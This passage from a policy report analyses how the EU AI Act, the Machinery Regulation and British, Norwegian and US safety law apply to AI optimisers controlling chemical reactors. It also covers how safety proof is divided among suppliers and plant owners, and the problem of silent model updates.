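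One part of the Act lists high-risk uses. For infrastructure, it covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but not chemical production. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines add that the organisation using the AI must have official status as a "critical entity". A chemical site that also heats a nearby town might qualify for its heating supply, but its reactor would not.

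A plant is more likely to come under the Act through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. These laws include the directives on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two examples of safety components that a chemical plant might use: an AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protective measures, and one that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown.

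An optimiser is harder to classify. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, so that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the new definition as narrower. However, the amended Act still covers any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the supplier intended it for.

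The Commission's draft applies this test to an AI that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. The AI counts as a safety component if, given the appliance's design, its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. The same reasoning suggests that the reactor's safeguards could affect whether its optimiser counts as a safety component. If the reactor has an independent clamp and trip, the supplier can argue that a bad set point does not endanger anyone. An inspector could reply that 154 °C passes the clamp and is unsafe when the jacket is scaled. The draft requires the danger to be more than a theoretical possibility but does not specify how likely it has to be. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

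The pressure equipment directive does not cover the assembly of equipment by a user on its own site, which is how many industrial installations are built. A complete chemical plant is therefore usually not a "product", though a packaged unit inside it may be. An optimiser sold separately can still qualify, because the Commission's draft includes add-ons, software updates and remote services.

### Dates, and machines that learn

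| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The EU Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, including infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and new AI requirements for machinery |

The Omnibus postponed both AI Act dates, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan for another extension, because the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear.

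A high-risk system already on the market before its application date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Whether retraining counts as such a change is therefore a legal question as well as an engineering one. A supplier that sells an optimiser in July 2028 has a reason to call every later version a minor update and to delay major improvements, even those that would make the model safer.

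The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires a third-party assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter the settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must also be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, so a silent update would leave a record.

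These rules cover machines such as compressors and stirrers, but not reactor vessels, which are pressure equipment. It is also debatable whether "self-evolving" describes a network that stops learning before its manufacturer sells it.

The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A compressor maker will then find the requirements in one law, but a supplier of AI for pressure vessels will still have to follow two laws.

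### What safety regulators have said

HSE considers that existing British law applies to AI because the law sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them. Employers must assess the risks, including cyber risks, of any AI that affects health and safety at work, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's central principle is that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. HSE wants AI eventually to be managed like any other risk.

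HSE has not yet said in detail what this means for a process plant. With support from the UK's AI Security Institute, it has studied how AI interacts with process safety at sites where a major accident is possible. Its plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how the law applies to AI, and research into whether relying on AI weakens people's performance in major-hazard industries. An earlier HSE report drew on about 250 cases of AI in development or use and named the control of equipment and process plant as one of four main areas, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*.

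Norway's Ocean Industry Authority, which supervises offshore oil and gas, also applies regulations that set required outcomes and leave companies to choose and justify how to achieve them. Under either regulator, an owner has to justify the 155 °C clamp without an official figure for how reliable an AI must be.

A report from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives more attention to the architecture. It says that AI systems can be effective and safe only if monitors limit them, and notes that engineers cannot trace the design intent in these systems as they can in conventional ones. This is close to the case for control-layer safeguards, although a nuclear site can usually justify spending far more on them than a small chemical plant can.

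### Dividing the proof among four companies

An AI project may involve a model developer, a control-system vendor, an integrator that connects their products, and the plant owner. Each has information that the others lack.

| Company | What it knows best | What it should have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data, known failures and differences between versions | Test results, and what each update changes |
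| Control-system vendor | How the controller applies limits and permissions | The clamp works, and the AI's account cannot edit it |
| Integrator | How signals, units and timers fit together on the site | A bad request stops at the clamp, and the fallback takes over |
| Plant owner | The chemistry, the hazards and the condition of the equipment | The limits are right, and the total risk is tolerable |

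Suppose a new version of the optimiser settles at 154 °C when the jacket has scale. The developer can show that the model passed its tests, none of which included scale. The vendor can show that the clamp worked, and the integrator can show that every signal arrived. The tank still overheats, even though all three may be right. Only the developer knew that the new version would run hotter, but the owner was the only party in a position to know about the scale.

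American process safety law puts the duty to manage change on the employer. OSHA's rule also requires contractors to tell the employer about any unique hazards their work presents, but only if they do maintenance, renovation or specialty work on or next to the process. That probably includes an engineer who installs the optimiser on site, but probably not a developer who updates it from another country.

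In British law, safety duties extend further up the supply chain. A government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* confirms that the duties of designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers of articles for use at work apply to AI software. Those with these duties must devise tests that can show the product is safe. A developer can do this for an optimiser built for one type of reactor, but it is much harder for a general-purpose language model, whose developer may not know that a chemical plant is using it.

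Under the EU AI Act, an owner that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But it does not have to do this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The original provider could include this restriction in its standard terms, leaving the owner with a provider's duties but without the information needed to meet them.

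### Is existing law enough?

Supporters of performance-based law point out that it already covers every event in the first table. A rule written for the neural networks of 2024 might not suit the agents of 2026, whereas a duty to control risk applies to both. That duty also clearly falls on the owner, who fails in it by connecting an AI without understanding it, just as they would by installing an untested valve.

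Fixed limits also make it easier for the owner to show that the safeguards are enough. If a clamp keeps set points between 145 and 155 °C, and the reactor can tolerate every sequence of set points in that range, an unannounced model update may cost money but cannot cause a runaway. The proof then concerns the clamp, the jacket and the chemistry, all of which the owner can inspect.

Critics reply that few plants can show this. The reactor can't once scale has built up in its jacket, so its safety still depends partly on how the model behaves. The owner cannot inspect that behaviour directly, and an update can change it suddenly. A model that keeps learning while it runs is even harder to check, because it has no separate versions to review. The recitals of the Omnibus support part of this criticism, listing unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness and lack of transparency among the AI-specific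 risks that call for requirements beyond ordinary product law.

The supporters have the better case on limits and bypasses. Raising a clamp to 158 °C is an ordinary engineering change, and a new law would add little to management of change. The critics are right about silent updates, because a duty to review changes beforehand does little good if the owner doesn't know about them. A large refinery can insist on notice in its contract, but a small plant that rents the same model as thousands of other customers probably can't.

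A narrow legal duty could close that gap by requiring any supplier whose AI writes to a control system to identify each version, give notice before changing it, and keep the old version available while the owner tests the new one. The developer would not have to prove that the owner's reactor is safe. If an urgent security fix made advance notice impossible, the supplier could disconnect the AI, and the plant would run on its fallback until the owner had tested the new version.
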